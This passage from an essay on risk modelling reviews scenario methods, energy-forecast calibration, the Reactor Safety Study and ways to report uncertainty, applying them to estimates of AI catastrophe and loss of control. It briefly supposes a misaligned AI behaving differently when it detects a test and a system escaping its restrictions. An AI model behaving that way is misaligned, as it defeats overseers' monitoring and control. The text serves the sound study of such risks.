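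The best-supported benefit is traceability. An outsider can find the score for one variable's effect on another, read the expert's reason for it and dispute it. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues also list reproducibility, but only in the sense that the same matrix always gives the same scenarios, and a second panel might fill in a different matrix. One researcher they quote warns that the experts' worldviews affect the results and that the formal method hides this. A score that a group agrees on may also reflect a majority vote or the influence of its most powerful members.

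CIB takes a lot of work. A typical analysis has 10 to 20 variables with two to four states each. With 15 variables of three states, there are 15 × 14 = 210 directed influences with nine scores each, or 1,890 scores, although many will be zero. *Introduction to the special issue ‘Integrated scenario building in energy transition research’* (Poganietz and Weimer-Jehle, 2020) describes the German study, which had 39 variables, as particularly demanding. At three states each, it would have needed more than 13,000 scores. Most teams therefore leave out variables that matter somewhat, and experts can spend a long time arguing about which ones.

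The researchers were much less careful in turning the stories into numbers. Formal methods for this exist, including Bayesian networks, but none of the 16 exercises used one. Researchers mostly chose plausible numbers by judgement. The stories also left many model inputs unspecified, so modellers had to set them according to what one team called the "spirit" of the story. Two modellers could therefore get different results from the same story. Several teams recommended revising the story after seeing the model's output, but few did so. Anyone who builds a careful matrix for an AI scenario and then quickly guesses the conditional probabilities will have the same problem.

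Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to use CIB, including its inventor, Weimer-Jehle. He and his colleagues say they can't tell how much publication bias affects the findings, and they ask researchers to report more of their failures. In *Linking qualitative scenarios with quantitative energy models* (2021), Prehofer, Kosow and colleagues also examined three of their own projects, partly because they had inside access to them. Reviews like these are more convincing about CIB's drawbacks than its benefits, and they don't measure whether its scenarios came true.

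### A test of the IPCC's emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, which six modelling teams had developed from four stories. The IPCC treated all of them as equally valid and gave no probabilities. Vanessa Schweizer later used CIB, while a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, to check whether each scenario's assumptions supported one another.

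*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) found that the IPCC's scenarios varied widely in consistency and included too few carbon-intensive futures. Schweizer describes an earlier version of the test in *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Some of the scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable periods of transition. Futures with very high emissions, possibly above any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the scores. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems. This suggests that these scenarios depended on a policy that their stories left implicit, and Schweizer recommends including such policies as variables.

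Poganietz and Weimer-Jehle think events have shown that the high-emission scenarios were the most relevant ones. Global emissions rose about as fast in the early 2000s as in the IPCC's highest scenarios. But researchers had reported this before Schweizer finished the test, so hindsight may have affected the scores, and emissions growth slowed in the 2010s. Self-consistency also doesn't measure probability, as the earlier example of the race and the cautious world showed. A safer conclusion is that a large group of experts had covered one part of the range thinly, and that a systematic search exposed the gap.

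The IPCC left out another group of futures on purpose. Its report mentions published scenarios in which protectionism or ethnic conflict leads to chaos within one or two decades. The IPCC reasoned that emissions might be low in such a world but people would have more immediate problems, so it didn't analyse these cases. That was sensible in a report about emissions, but a reader who took the 40 scenarios as a picture of what the century might bring would have seen no collapses and could easily have forgotten why they were missing.

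### Forecasts that missed their ranges

A 1972 forecast put US energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but the actual figure was 105. The forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 per cent a year, as it had for two decades. Their model contained no causes of that growth, so it couldn't account for the effect of the jump in oil prices a year later.

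We can learn much more about calibration from a large set of forecasts with ranges than from one bad forecast. Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, and several colleagues compared the US Energy Information Administration's projections for 1990 with the actual figures for more than 170 sectors that produce or consume energy (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994, *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*). The agency made the projections in 1983, 1985 and 1987, and gave a low, a central and a high figure for each sector.

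Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, explains how the team measured the errors:

x = (actual figure − central projection) / (distance from the central projection to the edge of the range)

An outcome at the edge of the range has x = 1 or −1, and one three times as far away has x = 3 or −3. The agency didn't say how often the actual figure should fall inside the range. Shlyakhter assumed 68 per cent, which is lenient because any higher figure would have made the ranges look worse. That leaves 32 per cent of outcomes outside the range. If the errors also followed a normal distribution, only 0.3 per cent of outcomes would have x above 3 or below −3.

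The real errors were much larger. Shlyakhter fitted them with a curve based on the idea that forecasters understate their uncertainty by a factor that varies from case to case. A parameter, u, measures how large the understatement tends to be. When u is 0, the curve is a normal distribution. For larger u, big errors become far more common, and the probability of an error beyond x is roughly

e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

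for u of at least 1 and x of at least 3. The energy projections fitted a curve with u = 3.4. That curve implies that about 72 per cent of outcomes fell outside the range and that more than a third were over three times as far away as its edge. To contain 95 per cent of the outcomes, the ranges would have had to be about nine times as wide.

This understates the problem, because Shlyakhter left out the 144 most extreme errors among the 544 projections. All 144 also fell outside their ranges, and including them brings the share of misses to nearly 80 per cent.

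However, a forecast could be good even when the actual figure fell outside its range. The agency got its low and high figures by changing a few inputs to its model, such as economic growth. If those inputs hardly affected a sector, its range was very narrow, and for some sectors the low and high figures were the same. Suppose the agency projected 100 with a range of 99 to 101, and the actual figure was 104. The projection was only 4 per cent too low, but x is 4. The ranges showed only how sensitive the model was to a few inputs, so readers who took them for the full uncertainty were badly misled.

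The agency also assumed that laws would stay the same. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* says this "virtually guarantees" errors. Sherwin (2018) notes that the projections also assume no major technological breakthroughs, but argues that their accuracy still matters if people use them to make decisions. SaferAI's cyberattack estimates need the same warning because they assume that defenders don't respond.

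More information didn't make the ranges more reliable. The 1987 projections for 1990 were somewhat closer than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside them about as often. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, found a similar problem in nuclear and particle physics. Between 15 and 30 per cent of older measurements were more than two stated standard deviations from later, more precise values, compared with the 5 per cent expected from a normal distribution. Better data may therefore not make an AI modeller's ranges better calibrated.

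One remedy is to base the range on past errors. In 2017 Lynn Kaack and colleagues tested this on the US energy projections and found that it described the uncertainty better than the agency's own alternative scenarios. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those from simple statistical models, such as one in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, as forecasters in the 2022 tournament did with AI.

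Past errors are a good guide only if future errors resemble them. Forecasters of AI test scores could use this remedy now, because they have several years of errors to work from, but no such record exists for forecasts of loss of control.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power stations. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took about 70 person-years. The team used event trees and fault trees to analyse two reactors, one from each of the two main American types.

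The study put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, because the containment building might hold or the wind might carry the radiation away from towns. For 100 reactors, it estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years. According to the executive summary, meteorites were about as likely to kill that many. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later deaths from cancer.

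By the same study's estimates, with 100 reactors the country had about a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year, or 14 per cent over 30 years. This figure is less comforting than the comparison with meteorites, which follows from the same estimates, but only the comparison was a headline.

Failures with a shared cause were one of the hardest parts of the calculation. Suppose two pumps each fail with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.000001. If whatever stops one always stops the other, the probability is 0.001, a thousand times higher. When the team didn't know how strongly two failures were linked, it generally used the geometric mean of these two extremes, about 0.00003 here. This is a convenient compromise, but it isn't based on data about the pumps.

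A fire at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama had shown the importance of such links a few months before the study came out. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems at once, because their cables ran through the same space. The operators still managed to cool the reactor.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

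After criticism of the study, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In September 1978 the group reported that it couldn't determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Its reasons included thin data, doubtful statistical methods, and the difficulty of allowing for shared causes of failure and human behaviour. The group also complained that the study was so hard to follow that reviewers struggled to trace individual calculations, and that the executive summary described the contents poorly.

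However, the group thought event trees and fault trees were sound methods and that the commission should use them more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) makes the more radical criticism that some important safety events are not "probability-measurable", so probability calculations aren't valid for them. If that is right, wider error bounds wouldn't be enough, because these events would have no well-defined probability to bound. The Lewis group's criticism is easier to act on, since an analyst can respond to it by widening the bounds.

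Ten weeks after the commission's statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A fault had stopped the normal supply of cooling water, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but failed to close. The operators misread their instruments, so they thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

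American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2 per cent at the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 13 per cent at its upper bound. The accident was therefore evidence against the central estimate, but one event isn't enough to establish the rate.

The accident at Three Mile Island also improved the reputation of the study's methods. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident involved all three. The study hadn't analysed a reactor of that make, and a similar analysis might have drawn attention to the relief valve. Official inquiries after the accident recommended using such analyses more widely.

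### Counting accidents

By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The observed rate of severe accidents depends on which accidents count as severe.

| What counts | Number by 2011 | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors with severe core damage in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
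| The same five, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |

All three rates are higher than the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000, and only the first is within its upper bound of 1 in 3,300. If the rate had been 1 in 20,000 for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more separate accidents by 2011 would have been about 4 per cent.

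People who think the study was roughly right can reply that it covered two American designs, while the reactor at Chernobyl was a Soviet design with very different safety features and no full containment building. American reactors had run for about 3,600 reactor-years by 2011, with one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one such accident was about 16 per cent, so the American record is compatible with the study's central estimate and also with a rate several times higher.

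Fukushima is hard to count for a different reason. Three reactors melted down there because one tsunami knocked out the power supplies they needed. Counting three independent failures exaggerates the evidence, but counting one accident leaves out the fact that neighbouring reactors can fail together. An analyst needs the count of reactors to estimate how often any given reactor will melt down, but the count of accidents is better for estimating how many separate disasters to expect.

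The dispute would be harder to settle for AI. Reactor analysts at least agree on what a reactor-year is and can inspect a core to see whether it melted. An AI modeller would have to decide whether to count companies, models or copies of a model, and whether a system briefly escaping its restrictions counts as a small accident or no accident.

### What reactor analysts had

Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. In the study's data, emergency diesel generators failed to start about three times in every 100 attempts. The team could combine many such figures to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody had seen. It had much less data on the links between failures and on how operators behave, so those parts of the estimate were weaker. Almost every step in the invented AI story has the same weakness. Developers can measure how often a monitoring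 program misses a planted fault, but a misaligned system might behave differently when it detects that a fault is a test.

A reactor also keeps the same basic design for decades, so last year's failures are relevant to next year's risk. AI developers replace their leading models much more often, and a new model may defeat a safeguard that worked on the old one. Even for reactors, the study had to use two plants to represent 100, and the accident at Three Mile Island showed how much the risk could depend on features specific to one manufacturer's reactors.

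Reactor operators also had near misses to learn from. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was the same make as Three Mile Island's. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions. His warning hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island when their own valve stuck 18 months later. In the terms of the invented story, a warning incident had occurred, but the arrow from it to better oversight was missing.

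After the Lewis review, the commission set up a programme to analyse such incidents. For each one, analysts take the failures that happened as given and use event trees to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. By adding up these probabilities, they can learn about meltdowns without waiting for one. For example, two incidents with chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of ending in a meltdown add 0.011 to the expected number of meltdowns.

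The programme's first report, in 1982, covered incidents from 1969 to 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the study's central estimate. Industry reviewers thought this was far too high. The result depends heavily on how much credit analysts give operators for noticing and fixing a problem. Analysing near misses therefore still requires judgement, but it gives people who disagree the same concrete cases to argue about.

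AI companies could do the same with their own incidents. When a system gets past one safeguard, analysts could ask which others were still in place and how likely each was to stop it. The answers would be rough, but experts can judge the odds in a specific incident more easily than the probability of catastrophe this century.

### Using the models without the totals

Engineers kept using reactor models after the commission withdrew its support for the total risk estimate, mainly to compare risks within one plant. If a model shows that a backup pump would cut the meltdown risk by half and a thicker pipe would cut it by 1%, the pump is probably the better investment even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten. The seven teams that analysed the ammonia plant also agreed much more closely on rankings than on frequencies.

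Rankings like these affected regulation. Several analyses found that a complete loss of alternating-current power, which drives most of a reactor's cooling pumps, contributed heavily to the risk. In 1988 the commission required American plants to show that they could survive such a loss for a set time, typically four or eight hours. The Fukushima accident later confirmed that the hazard was serious, but power there was out for more than a week, much longer than regulators had planned for.

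A ranking can still be right when the total risk estimate is far off, but only if the error affects all the routes to disaster about equally. Analysts who overlook a shared cause of failure may rank two safeguards highly even though both would fail together. The ranking also leaves out any route that nobody has put in the model. This is a greater danger for AI than for a machine whose pipes and cables an inspector can trace.

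## False precision and how to report uncertainty

False precision means stating a result more exactly than the evidence and the model's structure warrant. In the illustrative Bayesian network, catastrophe has a probability of 2.22 per cent. The two decimal places help anyone who repeats the calculation with the same made-up inputs check their arithmetic. But if someone quotes 2.22 per cent as the risk of a real catastrophe, readers will assume that the evidence rules out 1 or 5 per cent.

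An exact figure is fine when the evidence supports it. For example, a fair European roulette wheel lands on any given number 1 time in 37, or 2.70 per cent of the time. A vague figure can still be wrong. If a forecaster doubles every risk, rounding the answers to the nearest 10 per cent doesn't remove the bias. Ranges can also be falsely precise when they are too narrow. Most outcomes fell outside the ranges in the US energy projections, and the Lewis review found that the error bounds in the Reactor Safety Study were too narrow as well.

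### A factor of 60

The 2.22 per cent is the product of three made-up numbers: 0.2 for misalignment, 0.37 for weak oversight together with wide deployment, and 0.3 for catastrophe once all three conditions hold. Suppose that reasonable experts could put misalignment anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 and the last step anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. With everything else fixed, the lowest and highest results are

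0.05 × 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.00185

0.5 × 0.37 × 0.6 = 0.111

The probability of catastrophe could therefore be anything from about 0.2 to 11 per cent, a factor of 60. Rounding 2.22 per cent to "about 2 per cent" would barely help, since it would still suggest that 0.2 and 11 per cent had been ruled out.

### A route that no range covers

All these results depend on the network having the right variables and arrows. Doubt about whether it does is called structural uncertainty, and widening the input ranges doesn't remove it.

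Suppose a foreign government could steal the system, strip out its safeguards and permanently lose control of the copy. Give this route an invented probability of 3 per cent, whatever the state of the other variables. The total probability of catastrophe becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0222) × (1 − 0.03) = 0.052

This is within the old range of 0.2 to 11 per cent, but that range didn't allow for theft, as a policy test shows. If a government bans wide deployment, the original network gives catastrophe a probability of zero, because every row for limited deployment in its table contains a zero. The result stays at zero whatever probabilities the analyst gives misalignment and the last step. Adding the theft route raises it to 3 per cent.

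Replacing the zeros with Henrion's base rate for unlisted causes would make the total more realistic. But someone would have to guess that rate, and it would not show that better security against theft could reduce the risk. Adding detail can make the problem worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that splitting a step into specific pathways "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert might have allowed for when judging the step as a whole.

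### How simulation and averaging hide doubt

Analysts often combine uncertain inputs by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the inputs, as SaferAI did for its cyberattack estimates. The spread of the results depends heavily on whether the errors in the inputs are independent.

Suppose the program draws values for misalignment and the last step from the ranges above, treating every doubling within a range as equally likely, and reports the middle 90 per cent of the results. If it draws the two inputs independently, the interval runs from 0.35 to 5.8 per cent, a factor of 17. If the inputs always rise and fall together, it runs from 0.23 to 9.0 per cent, a factor of 40. Independent draws give a narrower interval because a high value for one input is usually paired with a middling or low value for the other. But an expert who underestimates how capable AI will become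 may well set both inputs too low.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a model multiplies ten numbers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 2^√10, or about 9. If all the errors go the same way, the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

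*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* nevertheless argues that giving every input a range and running a simulation can support overall conclusions with high confidence, such as 90 per cent confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. The simulation can justify that confidence only if the model includes the main routes to harm and the main links between errors.

Averaging experts' estimates hides how much they disagree. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. The average is 12.6 per cent, which neither group believes. A government given only that average couldn't tell whether the experts were divided or all agreed on 12.6 per cent. If they agreed, further argument among them would be unlikely to change much, but finding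 out why two groups are 250-fold apart could completely change the policy. The choice of average also matters. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is only 1.6 per cent.

A single figure can also hide a lopsided distribution. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole distribution because "means are misleading" when inputs span several orders of magnitude. The distribution is more informative, but a decision based on expected harm still needs the mean, as it does with the 2023 model of Carlsmith's argument.

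### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that better reporting can't make these numbers reliable enough. A government that restricts people's freedom must justify it, and in their view a forecaster can justify a probability only by past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

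Estimates of asteroid risk have a sound justification because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable set of past cases for AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but this would be the risk from current technology, not from the future systems that people worry about.

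A Bayesian network derives the probability of catastrophe step by step from experts' guesses about companies and governments, whereas the asteroid calculation uses physics and measurements. The derivation makes the guesses easier to inspect but no more reliable, so the network does not supply the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing.

The remaining source of probabilities is judgement, and judgements can differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower than that.

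Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of the better forecaster coming out ahead on a logarithmic score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

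This goes too far, because the test they describe consists almost entirely of questions about common events. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probabilities are about one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1 per cent were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 per cent. A few hundred questions about rare events could therefore expose the exaggeration. It is harder to answer their other objection, that someone good at judging rare floods or coups may not be good at judging loss of control over AI.

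They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". Taken strictly, that condition rules out any costly precaution whose only benefit is to reduce the risk, just as a government would if it were sure the risk was negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that it is hard to be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain. Hickman (2024), of the forecasting company Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or distant events can still be useful for policy.

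### What rounding costs

Leaving out numbers can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells this story and tests whether forecasters' exact numbers contain information that vaguer expressions would lose.

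They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The team measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into categories, rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and recalculated the score.

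| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Three equal | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Seven equal | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven official phrases, such as "remote" | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses in accuracy look enormous partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Even so, the study is strong evidence against reducing such forecasts to "likely" and "unlikely", though much weaker evidence for using decimal places. Rounding to seven categories made the average forecaster only slightly less accurate, and the team estimated that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide.

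But equal categories suit rare events poorly. The lowest of the seven runs from 0 to 14 per cent, so every answer from 0.2 to 11 per cent in the invented example would become about 7 per cent. The official phrases have narrower categories at the ends of the scale, which probably explains why the superforecasters lost so much less with them. Rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates in the lowest category worsened their mean score across questions by 3.4 per cent but improved the median by 0.5 per cent, and it improved both under logarithmic scoring. Many of them had evidently been too sure that something wouldn't happen.

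These results may not apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe. On average, the participants made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The organisers could also check the outcome of every question, whereas a forecaster of human extinction can't find out whether 2 per cent was a better estimate than 4 per cent. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", although using too few categories makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate.

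The study also didn't test how readers interpret numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. Readers in the Defense Intelligence Agency's trial of percentages also liked the numbers without knowing how accurate they were.

The study therefore supports giving numbers for the parts of a catastrophe model that events will soon test, such as whether a company will shorten its safety testing after a rival's release. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept such forecasts. Neither work justifies quoting the overall probability of catastrophe to two decimal places.

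### Matching the report to the decision

Some decisions don't require the total. In the illustrative network, a treaty that keeps competitive pressure low reduces the probability of weak oversight together with wide deployment from 0.37 to 0.02, and a licensing rule reduces it to 0.027. The probabilities of misalignment and the last step multiply both figures equally, so the treaty is better for every value in their ranges. A ranking of influences is enough to choose between policies of similar cost even when the total is uncertain by a factor of 60, but not to decide whether either policy is worth its cost.

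Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how the result changes, is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Varying only misalignment moves the illustrative result between 0.6 and 5.6 per cent, and varying only the last step moves it between 0.7 and 4.4 per cent. Research on misalignment could therefore narrow the result more, but only because misalignment was given a wider range. Doubling either input doubles the result, so a group that gave the last step the wider range would reach the opposite conclusion.

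An interval suits a decision with a fixed threshold. A government that refuses to accept a risk above 0.1 per cent can act on "0.2 to 11 per cent", as long as it trusts the model's structure. If its threshold were 1 per cent, which lies inside the interval, it would need better evidence or a rule for deciding without it. The report should state whether the interval contains every result the analyst considers possible or only the middle 90 per cent.

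Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different pair of numbers, called belief and plausibility. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the belief in a star is 1/6, because the evidence supports only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the evidence excludes only two sides. The gap between the two numbers represents ignorance. Someone who judged only by the three visible sides would give a star a probability of 1/3, which would not show how much is unknown.

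When the gap is wide, it may be worthwhile for a government to look for evidence before it makes a costly choice. Combining experts' judgements this way is difficult, though. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15 per cent confident of catastrophe and another 20 per cent. If each expert assigns the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 per cent. If each assigns the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule for handling conflict.

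*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses likelihood bands to reduce false precision. Most span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Assessors choose a band and one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. If permanent loss of control belongs in the top severity level, a probability of 0.2 per cent gives a risk level of 8, and both 2.22 and 11 per cent give 9, so the factor of 60 between the lowest and highest estimates becomes a difference of one level.

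This makes bands suitable for sorting systems into broad groups, such as those that need monitoring, those that need extra safeguards and those that a company shouldn't deploy. They are much less useful for measuring progress, because a safeguard that cut the risk from 9 to 2 per cent would leave it in the same band. A cut from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent would look like more progress because it crosses a boundary.

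When assessors still disagree after discussion, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest well-justified estimate instead of an average. This keeps a pessimist's warning visible, but a larger team will tend to produce a higher maximum even if the system is no more dangerous. The headline result is the highest risk level in any scenario, so it doesn't rise when there are many routes to disaster. Ten separate routes with a probability of 5 per cent each would give the same result as one, although their combined probability could be as high as 50 per cent. Assessors must record how sensitive their estimates are to important assumptions, and anyone using the headline result should read those records.

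If the analyst has used only one network, none of these formats shows whether it has a missing route or a reversed arrow. To expose such errors, the analyst can put the results of several networks side by side. The table does this for the original network, the version in which deployment affects competitive pressure, and the version with the theft route.

| Illustrative probability of catastrophe | No new policy | Treaty | Licensing rule | Both |
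|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure affects deployment | 2.2% | 0.12% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| Deployment affects pressure | 2.2% | 0.33% | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| Pressure affects deployment, plus theft | 5.2% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The first two networks still support different policies, so a government that can't tell which network is right has a reason to adopt both. If theft is possible, the two policies together reduce the risk by only about 40 per cent, and protecting the system from thieves becomes more urgent. Averaging the three rows would hide both points. An analyst can't list every possible structure, but can ask critics of the model which changes are most likely to reverse the recommendation and add a row for each.
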